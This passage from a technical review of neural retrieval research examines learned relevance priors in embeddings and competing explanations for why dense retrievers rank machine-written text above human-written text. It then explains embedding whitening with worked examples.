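Here $\phi(d)$ is the document's embedding, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The classifier is trained on the positives and negatives from the retriever's training set. Its log-odds estimate $\ln p_+(d)/p_-(d)$ plus a constant, where $p_+(d)/p_-(d)$ is the ratio from the contrastive loss with the queries averaged out.

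They chose bge-en-icl (BGE) because its training data, about 2.3 million different positives and 13 million negatives, is public. They then checked whether the classifier could tell relevant from unjudged documents it had not seen. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random relevant document scores higher than a random unjudged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Content | AUC, 95% interval |
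|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | 0.926–0.940 |
| Climate-FEVER | Claims about the climate | 0.886–0.911 |
| MIRACL | Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.834–0.845 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries, Wikipedia answers | 0.753–0.772 |
| MS MARCO | Web search | 0.590–0.648 |
| LoTTE | Stack Exchange | 0.546–0.550 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 0.450–0.545 |
| NFCorpus | Medical articles | 0.426–0.500 |

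The high values have fairly mundane causes. People wrote the FEVER claims from popular Wikipedia articles, so the relevant documents concern famous subjects, while many of the others are stubs about villages and insects. In Climate-FEVER, the relevant documents are about the climate, while the unjudged ones can be about any subject. MIRACL's annotators wrote their queries from the first 100 words of an article, so opening paragraphs are more likely to be relevant. The near-chance results in SciFact and NFCorpus could mean that relevant and unjudged documents don't differ systematically, that the embeddings don't capture the difference, or that the classifier doesn't generalise to these collections.

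To find out which kinds of document have a high prior, Valentini and colleagues gave a language model 500 pairs of documents, each with one from the top quarter of the prior and one from the bottom quarter, and asked it to describe the difference. A second model then sorted 250 new documents using only that description, and was right 73.6% of the time for LoTTE and 69.2% for MS MARCO. In LoTTE, the high-prior answers were theoretical explanations and the low-prior ones were step-by-step instructions, so the plain advice about the burnt hand would probably have a low prior. In MS MARCO, the high-prior pages were clean educational texts, and the low-prior ones were badly formatted or commercial.

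On most datasets the prior also rises with document length, with a correlation of 0.45 on Climate-FEVER and 0.17 on MIRACL. This is compatible with the higher scores that short documents got in the brevity test of Fayyaz and colleagues, because that test added filler to a fixed piece of evidence, whereas the longer documents here also tend to be fuller accounts of better-known subjects. A retriever can score documents lower for filler and also score these fuller documents higher.

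Valentini and colleagues also fitted separate classifiers to the vectors of BGE and two other retrievers, NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. On 10,000 documents from each collection, the correlations between the classifiers' scores were 0.49 to 0.54 for LoTTE and 0.55 to 0.69 for MIRACL. Valentini and colleagues attribute this agreement to the retrievers' overlapping training data. However, all three classifiers learned from the same million documents with the same labels. This weakens the evidence for their explanation, because classifiers fitted to any three good sets of embeddings might agree about as well.

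### Did fine-tuning create the prior?

A high AUC shows that the vectors encode a difference between relevant and unjudged documents, but that difference may not come from training on relevance labels. A language model learns a great deal about topic, fluency and format before retrieval training. A linear classifier can also detect differences that barely affect the retriever's scores, as with style in the Qwen embeddings.

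Valentini and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with Mistral-7B, the language model that BGE's developers fine-tuned. BGE had a higher AUC than Mistral on eight of ten datasets, and on five of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The gap was largest on the four datasets at the top of the table. Mistral was ahead only on SciFact and NFCorpus, where both models were close to chance. So some of the prior comes from the original language model, and fine-tuning makes it easier to read from the vectors.

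This comparison still cannot isolate the effect of the relevance labels. BGE's fine-tuning data also includes classification and clustering tasks, as Valentini and colleagues acknowledge. They also used Mistral's last-token vector for the comparison, but Mistral was not trained to summarise a passage in that vector, so BGE may do better partly because its vectors are better summaries in general. A fairer baseline would be a model trained contrastively on unlabelled text only.

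### Does the prior affect search?

If a retriever uses the prior, relevant documents with a low prior should be harder to find. For all three retrievers, findability rose with the prior. The trend was clear on six datasets, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and weaker on the rest. With BM25, findability rose with the prior on LoTTE, fell on MIRACL and stayed flat on MS MARCO. This inconsistency makes it less likely that high-prior documents are simply easier for any search method to find.

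Documents with a high prior might still have easier queries. To reduce this problem, Valentini and colleagues took 1,000 MIRACL paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior and matched each with the most similar paragraph from the bottom tenth. They measured similarity on ten features, including length, perplexity, word rarity, the density of names and numbers, and the paragraph's position in its article. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote four queries for every paragraph. The dense retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily, but the gap was much smaller for BM25. The paired paragraphs had similar perplexity and length, so these properties probably don't explain much of this result.

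Fame was not among the ten features, so it could explain some of this. In Valentini and colleagues' example pair, the high-prior paragraph describes the National Railway Museum in York, and the low-prior one describes a commercial building in New Providence, Iowa. One query generated for the second is about how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters. Many other Wikipedia paragraphs would answer it at least as well, so a retriever that ranks those first is not making an error. Valentini and colleagues call the evidence from real retrievers suggestive.

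### Changing only the negatives

The formula also suggests that training with in-batch negatives would keep the model from learning to favor polished text. These negatives are positives for other queries, so if 60% of the positives are polished, about 60% of the negatives are too, and the surface term becomes $\ln(0.60/0.60)=0$.

In recommender systems, engineers treat this cancellation as a problem. According to *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), popular items appear as in-batch negatives more often than others, so training pushes their scores down too far. The usual remedy is to subtract the logarithm of an item's batch frequency from its score during training. The trained model's scores then include popularity again, which is desirable when the aim is to predict clicks.

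Huang and colleagues used the same effect to test where a preference for machine-written text comes from. The test collections contain human-written passages and language-model rewrites intended to preserve their meaning. In a comparison of 13 retrievers, those trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the rewrites most consistently. The preference score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher ranks counting for more. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MS MARCO three times, changing only the negatives.

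| Negatives | Human share minus machine share | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch and one hard negative per query | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One hard negative per query | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Averaged over 14 datasets, machine-written passages make up about 51% of the weighted top five with in-batch negatives and about 55% in both other settings. This order matches the prediction, and Huang and colleagues found it again with two other random seeds when they averaged the absolute value of the preference. With in-batch negatives, the model still has a preference on some collections even though the average is near zero. On TREC-COVID, a set of biomedical articles, the value is −0.182.

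Adding in-batch negatives to the hard ones weakens the preference only slightly. This may be because the surface term in the exact formula compares documents with the same meaning, while in-batch negatives are mostly about unrelated subjects. Nearly all the negatives close to a query's subject are hard ones from the general collection, so they determine how much the model favors polish.

Hard negatives are also more difficult to tell from the positive, which could itself have caused the preference. As a control, Huang and colleagues had BM25 pick each query's hard negative from passages marked as relevant to *other* queries. The preference was again −0.023, so it seems to depend more on where the negatives come from than on how hard they are, although the smaller pool probably also supplied somewhat easier negatives.

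In this control, NDCG@5 was 0.478, barely above the figure for in-batch negatives alone, so most of the small gain from hard negatives disappeared along with the preference. The reason could be that the negatives were easier. Part of the gain may also come from the prior itself, because a retriever that has seen ordinary unlabelled text as negatives learns which passages rarely answer anything. The loss from in-batch training is largest on Touché-2020, a set of arguments, and on two small sets of web queries with thorough labels. On four datasets, including FEVER and NFCorpus, in-batch training gave better results than the standard mixture.

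### When a learned prior is useful

Some passages are useless to almost anyone who searches. In *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning*, Chang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) give the example of a guitar listing in which one passage begins "We're not here to talk about that guitar." They fine-tuned a language model on MS MARCO's positive and negative passages without the queries, so it could learn only a prior, meaning how likely a passage is to be relevant whatever the query. Using its scores, they could delete at least 25% of the collection before indexing, and four kinds of search system, including BM25 and TAS-B, stayed within 5% of their original effectiveness.

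The model's AUC was only 0.68, but simpler signals did far worse. GPT-2's perplexity reached 0.54, and the length of TAS-B's document vectors, which scales a document's score for every query, was no better than chance for choosing which documents to delete. On TREC-COVID, whose documents are very different from the web pages in the training data, deleting low-scoring documents even improved the results of BM25 and TAS-B.

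If annotators rarely mark a certain type of document as relevant, a prior learned from their labels removes that type, and an evaluation that uses labels made the same way doesn't detect the loss. The largest version of the model could delete 60% of the collection without harming BM25 when tested on MS MARCO's own test queries, which have about one labelled passage each, but only 30% when tested on a set of queries with more than 200 judgements each. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the distribution of the sparse labels.

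A prior helps as long as the documents people need resemble the ones annotators marked. In a collection where polished texts are no more likely than plain ones to be relevant, the bonus for polish should be zero, but a retriever with the prior from the earlier example still adds 1.25. Valentini and colleagues distinguish between badly formatted commercial pages, for which a low prior is justified, and how-to guides or mid-article paragraphs, which annotators had few occasions to mark. They found worse results for some documents than for others, but no drop in average effectiveness.

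## Why do many retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues named this preference "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024). The machine-written versions keep nearly the same meaning as the human ones, so the preference probably comes from surface features of the text. Methods that match words, such as BM25, show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

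Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that retrievers favor predictable text because they are built from language models. The other is that they learn to prefer machine-written text from the relevance labels used in training. Only the first predicts that retrievers never trained on such labels would also have this preference.

To measure the bias, researchers usually put both versions of every passage into one collection. They compute NDCG twice from the same ranking, once counting only the human versions as relevant and once only the machine versions, and then take

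$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}\times100$$

Negative values mean that the machine versions rank higher. At −67, their NDCG is twice that of the human versions.

### Perplexity as the cause

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite relevant documents from three collections at six sampling temperatures. At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. As the temperature rose, the rewrites' average perplexity (measured with BERT) rose, and their average score from ANCE, a retriever trained on MS MARCO, fell. The correlation between these averages was below −0.8 in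 every collection. Annotators compared 20 rewrites per temperature and collection with the originals and judged at least 95% equally relevant.

Small differences in meaning could still affect the scores, so Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph. In the graph, a document's meaning affects its perplexity, since casual conversation is easier to predict than a research paper. Meaning also affects the score, through the document's true relevance. A plain correlation between perplexity and score would therefore mix the effect of perplexity with that of meaning. In the graph, the document's source, human or machine, also affects perplexity, but it doesn't affect meaning, and it affects the score only through perplexity.

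This last feature lets source serve as an instrument. An instrument must be related to the supposed cause and may affect the outcome only through that cause. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives a famous example from economics, in which researchers used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages.

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect with two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts perplexity from source. Since source has only two values, the prediction is just the average perplexity of the human versions or that of the machine versions. The second regression fits the retrieval scores to these two predictions. A line through two averages has the slope

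$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{mean machine score}-\text{mean human score}}{\text{mean machine perplexity}-\text{mean human perplexity}}$$

They computed it for six retrievers. Asterisks mark estimates with a p-value below 0.05. "BERT" and "RoBERTa" stand for retrievers fine-tuned from those language models.

| Collection | BERT | RoBERTa | ANCE | TAS-B | Contriever | coCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
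| DL19 (web search) | −9.32* | −28.15* | −0.52* | −0.96* | −0.02 | −0.69* |
| TREC-COVID | −1.69* | 2.42 | 0.09 | −0.48* | −0.05* | −0.32* |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | −2.44 | −6.42* | −0.23 | −0.39 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

The retrievers score on different scales, so the sizes of the estimates can be compared only within a column. Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, as the explanation predicts, but only ten are significant, and only one of those ten is on SCIDOCS.

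The two positive estimates are a problem for the perplexity explanation. On TREC-COVID, RoBERTa and ANCE gave the machine versions slightly lower scores on average, although the difference may be due to chance. Yet both clearly ranked machine versions higher, with a relative Δ of −48 and −34 respectively for the top three results. The regression averages over all relevant documents, of which TREC-COVID has hundreds per query, while the ranking measure depends on the few at the top. An average effect of perplexity with the wrong sign cannot explain why machine text took those top places.

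### What the regression credits to perplexity

The formula for $\hat\beta$ contains nothing specific to perplexity except the number in the denominator. Suppose rewriting changes perplexity by $\Delta P$ and length by $\Delta L$, and the retriever responds to them with strengths $\beta_P$ and $\beta_L$. The estimate is then

$$\hat\beta=\beta_P+\beta_L\,\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta P}$$

On TREC-COVID, the machine versions are about 32 words shorter on average, and their perplexity is about 0.41 lower on Wang and colleagues' scale. A retriever that ignored perplexity and deducted 0.01 points per word would score the machine versions 0.32 higher, and the regression would give a perplexity effect of −0.78. Differences in word choice or sentence structure would affect the estimate in the same way.

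Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that source affects the score only through perplexity. According to Tsao and colleagues, researchers cannot test an assumption of this kind without making further ones. They also describe a second difficulty when the supposed cause combines several components. For example, a year of education may be a year of law or of carpentry, and the estimate depends on which kind the instrument changes. Perplexity also combines several components, because it averages over every word in the text. A rewrite can lower it with more common words, stock phrases or more regular grammar, and a retriever may respond differently to each.

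The temperature experiment partly answers the first objection. All its rewrites come from Llama 2, so any other differences between that model's writing and people's should stay roughly constant. But changing the temperature also changes the words, which may affect the score in ways unrelated to how predictable they are. The experiment also covers only a narrow range of perplexity. Between temperatures 0 and 0.6, the perplexity gap between human and machine versions shrinks by only 0.01 to 0.03, out of about 0.4. The gap presumably shrinks further at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, but the experiment probably still doesn't cover most of the difference between human and machine text.

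As a rough check on the perplexity explanation, we can multiply the published coefficient $\hat\beta$ by the perplexity gap to get the machine versions' average lead in score. For BERT on SCIDOCS, the perplexity gap shrinks by 7% between temperatures 0 and 0.6. If perplexity alone produced the lead, the lead should also shrink by 7%, from 0.94 to 0.87, but it only falls to 0.93. For RoBERTa, the lead falls from 2.47 to 2.46. Wang and colleagues consider changes of this size comparable to sampling error, so this is only weak evidence against the perplexity explanation.

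### The gradient argument

Wang and colleagues also offer a reason why retrievers should respond to perplexity. BERT learned to fill in missing words before it was trained for retrieval. They compare the gradients of the two training losses, which show how each loss changes when a document's token vectors change slightly. If three conditions hold, every entry of one gradient is a positive multiple of the matching entry of the other. A small change to those vectors that makes the text more predictable to BERT then also raises its relevance score.

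The proof assumes that the averaged vectors of a query and its relevant document point in exactly the same direction, that the weight matrix of BERT's word-prediction component has rows of length one at right angles to each other, and that this component can still recover the words from the encoder's vectors after fine-tuning. It also replaces a nonlinear step in the word prediction with a linear one, and covers only retrievers that average their token vectors.

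The argument is weaker when a retriever uses cosine similarity, because of the first condition. If two vectors point in the same direction, their cosine is 1, and no rewording can raise it. With a dot product, the score can still rise if the document's vector gets longer.

The proof leads to two testable predictions. First, the preference should appear in any retriever of this type, because the proof doesn't use relevance labels. Wang and colleagues do call source bias an inherent issue in retrievers built on pretrained language models. Second, retrievers that rank better should be more biased, because better language modelling should both improve rankings and strengthen the bias.

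### Before and after fine-tuning

Xion and Nejdl, in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that earlier studies had tested only fully trained retrievers, and that the retrievers they re-examined had all been trained on MS MARCO. They therefore compared models before and after that training. Before MS MARCO training, the two AugTrievers had learned from automatically generated queries and the other models from unlabelled text. The table gives relative Δ for the first result.

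| Model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight values are positive and four are negative, and the same model can rank human text higher on one dataset and machine text higher on the other. This is hard to explain if the preference for machine text comes from pretraining. After fine-tuning, seven of the eight values are negative.

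Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but three of the eight values moved the other way. The training seems instead to replace whatever preference a model had with a usually milder one for machine text. The AugTriever results on SciFact deserve little weight because these models rarely found the right passage after fine-tuning. The −75.9 comes from about 20 of 300 queries with the machine version on top and 9 with the human version on top. Contriever kept most of its accuracy, so its reversal is better evidence. The E5 version that its developers fine-tuned also retrieves well, with values of −22.7 and −29.4.

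When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned the models on human-written NQ320K passages, all four came to prefer human text on that dataset (+32.6 to +96.4). Fine-tuning on SciFact gave mixed results. They then repeated both runs with Llama 2's versions of the same passages, and seven of the eight values were negative, meaning a preference for machine text. Contriever's value on NQ320K was +96.4 after training on the human passages and −49.7 after training on the machine ones. The questions were the same and the passages had nearly the same meaning, so the wording of the training text must have caused the difference.

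They tested the perplexity explanation separately, using each retriever's own encoder to measure perplexity. They attached BERT's word-prediction component to the fine-tuned encoder and computed the perplexity of both versions of each relevant passage. If low perplexity raises a passage's score, the version with lower perplexity should usually score higher. It did so in about half of the pairs or fewer, as expected by chance. On SciFact, the figure was 42.2% for the original Contriever and 46.1% for the Contriever trained on MS MARCO.

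The second number is more informative because that version of Contriever does rank machine text higher. But the perplexities may be poor estimates, since fine-tuning changes the encoder and not the attached component. The test also counts a tiny difference in perplexity as much as a large one.

### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues compare a wider range of models. They measure each model's preference by the difference between the human and machine shares of its top five results. Five of the retrievers (ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE and DRAGON) were trained mainly on relevance labels. Each was tested on 14 datasets, and all 70 results favour machine text, 61 of them significantly.

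Five general-purpose embedding models and three trained without relevance labels gave no such uniform result. SimCSE, one of the three trained without labels, started from BERT but favours human text on 13 of the 14 datasets. If the preference came from BERT, SimCSE should have it too. Among the general-purpose models, GTE favours machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favours human text on most. Some of the general-purpose models were also trained on relevance data, so labels do not always lead to a strong preference.

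Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the three label-free models on MS MARCO, which raised the number of values favouring machine text from 16 to 38 out of 42. In eight cases the preference moved towards human text, and each time the model had started with a stronger preference for machine text. This resembles what Xion and Nejdl found. The effect extends beyond MS MARCO, since the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, trained only on Natural Questions, favours machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263.

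That last result seems to contradict the preference for human text that Xion and Nejdl found after training on NQ320K, which comes from the same Google queries. Hard negatives may explain the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues used hard negatives from all of Wikipedia, while Xion and Nejdl describe none, and in the previous section's negative-sampling experiment, training without them left little preference for machine text. Xion and Nejdl's models may also have been trained on the human versions of some test passages.

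The comparison also counts against the prediction that better retrievers are more biased. Averaged over the 14 datasets, DRAGON has an NDCG@5 of 0.594 and ANCE has 0.498, yet their preferences are almost equal, at −0.099 and −0.106. BGE, a general-purpose model, retrieves about as well as DRAGON, but its average preference is only −0.013.

Some of these results depend on the measure. Huang and colleagues count every passage in the top five, whereas relative Δ counts only relevant ones. The finished E5 favours human text on Natural Questions by Huang and colleagues' measure (+0.153), but Xion and Nejdl found that it favours machine text on NQ320K by relative Δ.

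### Length

The brevity tests described earlier suggest that being shorter could help machine versions rank higher. Huang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write versions that averaged 3% to 45% longer than the human originals. With these longer versions, 34 of the 70 values for the five label-trained retrievers still significantly favoured machine text, and five now significantly favoured human text.

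Length may therefore explain much of the bias, but not all of it. The new versions are longer than the originals, so any penalty for length now lowers the scores of machine text, and the remaining preference may be an underestimate. But the control also changed which model wrote the text, so some of the drop may come from differences between Qwen's and Llama 2's writing.

### What relevant passages and machine text have in common

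If retrievers learn to prefer machine text from relevance labels, machine text should resemble the passages that annotators marked as relevant. Huang and colleagues find this resemblance in MS MARCO, where machine text differs from human text in the same two ways that relevant passages differ from the rest of the collection. Its perplexity is lower, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.21 for relevant passages), and its words are slightly rarer, by 0.15 (0.05 for relevant passages). The perplexity gap between machine and human text also appears when perplexity is measured with Qwen3-8B. Machine versions are then more predictable in all 12 distinct collections, and in MS MARCO their average perplexity is 11.1, against 15.0 for the human versions.

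However, perplexity is only very weakly related to the scores. Across Huang and colleagues' roughly 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between the two is between −0.033 and −0.021 for the five retrievers, which corresponds to at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Wang and colleagues found correlations stronger than −0.8, but they correlated averages over many documents at each temperature, which removes nearly all the variation due to content. The two results are compatible because most documents in Huang and colleagues' pairs differ in meaning, which affects the scores far more than anything else. Two versions of one passage match the query almost equally well, so a small advantage could decide their order. But a correlation this weak gives little reason to think that perplexity is the main source of that advantage.

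Perplexity and word rarity are only two measurable properties, so Huang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance in the embeddings themselves. They subtracted the embedding of each human-written passage from that of its machine-written version and averaged the differences over a dataset. This average gives the direction in which machine rewriting typically moves an embedding. They computed a second direction from MS MARCO. For each query, they subtracted the embedding of a passage that BM25 ranked highly from that of the relevant passage, then averaged the differences over queries.

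In most datasets the two directions have a cosine above 0.108, which two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never reach. This comparison is a weak test because real embeddings are not spread out evenly. For a stricter test on DRAGON, Huang and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of individual human-to-machine differences, which keeps the shape of the data but destroys any common direction. None of 1,000 such trials matched the observed alignment.

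We would expect this alignment if retrievers learned the preference from labels, but it does not prove that they did. Relevant passages score higher than the negatives, and in these retrievers machine versions score higher than human ones. Both differences therefore tend to raise the dot product with typical queries, so some alignment is likely wherever the preference came from. The average direction is also only a small part of how rewriting changes a passage's embedding. In FEVER, the average cosine between an individual difference and the average direction is 0.15, and for one passage it is −0.22. The experiments that changed the training data give better evidence that training matters.

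### Can the explanations be combined?

The explanations partly address different questions, since Wang and colleagues propose a property that raises a text's score, and Huang and colleagues propose how retrievers learn to score it higher. If relevant passages in the training data are more predictable than the negatives, a retriever can learn to score predictable text higher, and machine text will then rank higher. Perplexity would be one of several learned cues, along with length, word choice and other features of style. Wang and colleagues' regression would then measure the combined effect of these cues in units of perplexity.

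The two accounts cannot be combined if the preference has to exist from the start, because results before fine-tuning are mixed and SimCSE ranks human text higher. The evidence for the training account is stronger, because changing the training data changed the preference. It does not show which properties of the data are responsible. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor but not the only cause, since changing the negatives also changes how difficult they are and how many are actually relevant.

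The bias also appears with text from models other than Llama 2. When Huang and colleagues used rewrites by Qwen3-32B on five datasets, the five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in all 25 cases, though each did so less strongly on average. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on SciFact with rewrites by four language models and found a bias towards machine text in 22 of 24 cases. The size of the bias varied a good deal. For RoBERTa, it was −12 with text by GPT-4 and −35 with text by GPT-3.5.

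The retrievers in all three studies are small by current standards, and none uses a language model with billions of parameters. Valentini and colleagues provide the closest evidence for larger models, having found signs of a learned relevance prior in three of them. But they did not compare human and machine text, and a prior for well-known subjects or thorough explanations need not favour either. If the training account is right, the preference of larger models will depend less on their size than on the passages and negatives their developers chose for training, and the reversal in Contriever suggests that training on machine-written passages would strengthen a preference for machine-written text.

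## What does whitening do to a set of embeddings?

Whitening transforms a set of embeddings to even out how far they spread in different directions. People who use a finished retriever often can't retrain it on different data, but they can whiten the embeddings it produces, which requires only a sample of embeddings and no labels or queries.

### Anisotropy

In many models, the embeddings of two random texts have a cosine far above zero, even though the texts usually have little to do with each other. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* because common tests for social bias in embeddings rely on cosines. For each of seven models, they took 2,000 random embeddings from a collection of Wikipedia articles and computed the cosines between them before and after whitening.

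| Model | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| SimCSE (from BERT) | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| SimCSE (from RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.042 |

The first two models are older and give each word a single fixed vector. In GPT-2, practically all embeddings point the same way. Sometimes a single dimension causes most of the effect. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found a mean cosine of 0.92 between random sentences in the multilingual model XLM-R, and one dimension contributed 0.77 of it.

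The mean cosine does not show how evenly the embeddings spread. If all vectors have length one, the mean cosine of random pairs equals the squared length of the average vector, so a high value means that the embeddings share an offset from the origin. The covariance matrix describes how they vary around that offset. Parupudi (2026) measured both the offset and the variation for 19 encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. E5-large, a contrastively trained model, has a mean cosine of 0.70, but no dimension accounts for more than 0.2% of its variance. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model without embedding training, has a lower mean cosine of 0.57, yet a single dimension accounts for 15% of its variance.

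Subtracting the average vector removes the offset, and this alone brings the mean cosine close to zero. The near-zero means in the table are therefore weak evidence that the rest of whitening worked. The standard deviations are better evidence. Cosines between vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$, and the five models with 768 dimensions come close to that. Subtracting the mean would not have been enough to bring GPT-2 near this value. By Parupudi's measurements, its embeddings effectively use only about two dimensions, and in two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71.

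### The algorithm

Whitening $n$ embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with $d$ dimensions takes five steps:

1. Compute the average embedding $\mu$ and subtract it from every embedding.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$.
3. Find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are $d$ directions at right angles to each other, along which the embeddings vary without correlation. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction.
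4. Rotate the embeddings so that these directions become the coordinate axes.
5. Divide the $k$-th coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, its standard deviation.

If the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, the whole procedure is

$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top(x-\mu)$$

On the sample used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, every coordinate of $z$ has mean zero and variance one, and no two coordinates are correlated. For other texts, this holds only approximately.

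A two-dimensional example is small enough to work through by hand. Let the covariance matrix be

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 9, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1. Two embeddings that are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ after subtracting the mean have a dot product of 6, and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.60.

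Rotation turns the two embeddings into $(2.83,\,1.41)$ and $(2.83,\,-1.41)$. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1 gives $(0.94,\,1.41)$ and $(0.94,\,-1.41)$. The dot product is now $0.89-2=-1.11$ and the squared length of each vector is 2.89, so the cosine is −0.38. The two embeddings were similar because both lay far along the direction in which the set varies most. Whitening shrinks the coordinate along that direction to a third of its size, which makes it smaller than the second coordinate, where the two embeddings have opposite signs.

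In general, if $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the coordinates of two embeddings after the rotation, their dot product after whitening is

$$z_a\cdot z_b=\sum_k\frac{a_k b_k}{\lambda_k}=(x_a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_b-\mu)$$

Agreement along a direction thus counts for less the more the embeddings vary in that direction.

### PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening

The procedure above is called PCA whitening because it uses the directions that principal component analysis finds. It is one of infinitely many ways to whiten the data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that a matrix $W$ whitens the data whenever $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$, and that any two such matrices differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. It also explains how the common choices differ.

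| Method | Matrix $W$ | $(3,1)$ becomes | $(1,3)$ becomes | Distinguishing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | $\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$ | (0.94, 1.41) | (0.94, −1.41) | The first coordinates capture as much of the original variation as possible |
| ZCA | $U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$ | (1.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 1.67) | The result stays as close as possible to the original vectors |
| Cholesky | $L^\top$, where $LL^\top=\Sigma^{-1}$ | (1.64, 0.45) | (−1.04, 1.34) | The last coordinate is a rescaled copy of the original one |

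The coordinates differ, but the cosine is −0.38 in every row because rotations preserve lengths and angles. The choice of rotation therefore makes no difference to a retriever that compares embeddings by dot product or cosine, as long as all eigenvalues are positive and whitening keeps all dimensions. It can matter when another neural network processes the whitened coordinates. In *Are ID Embeddings Necessary?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fed whitened embeddings of product descriptions into a recommendation model and got the best results with ZCA on most of their datasets.

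The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening also matters when someone drops dimensions to save storage. With PCA whitening, dropping the last coordinates removes the directions of least variance. In the example, this would leave only the first coordinate, which is 0.94 for both embeddings, so their cosine would rise from −0.38 to 1. With ZCA whitening, each coordinate mixes all the directions. Dropping the last one leaves 1.67 and −0.33, so their cosine becomes −1.

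### Standardisation and decorrelation penalties

Standardisation divides each original coordinate by its own standard deviation, without rotating first. Both coordinates in the example have variance 5, so standardisation divides both by $\sqrt5$ and the cosine stays at 0.60. The correlation between the coordinates stays at 0.8, and the variances along the two diagonals become 1.8 and 0.2, so their ratio is still nine to one. Holstege and colleagues point out that the effect of standardisation depends on the coordinate system. If we rotated the example by 45 degrees first, standardising it would whiten it completely.

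Zhang and colleagues also test a compromise, which divides the dimensions into groups and whitens each group separately. This removes correlations within each group but not those between groups. With a single group this is ordinary whitening, and with one dimension per group it is standardisation.

A decorrelation penalty works during training instead. It is an extra term in the loss that grows with the covariances between dimensions, for example

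$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings in the current batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the matrix in the example, the sum is $4^2+4^2=32$. Whitening afterwards makes the covariances exactly zero on the fitted sample, while a penalty only pushes them down as far as the task loss allows. The penalty in this form also leaves the variances free, so one dimension can still dominate.

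A penalty also changes what the encoder learns to compute, while whitening leaves the encoder as it is. Full-rank whitening is reversible, so the embeddings keep the same information. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) describes a method between the two, which trains a decorrelating transformation at every layer of a network alongside the task and so avoids computing eigenvectors.

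### Estimating the small eigenvalues

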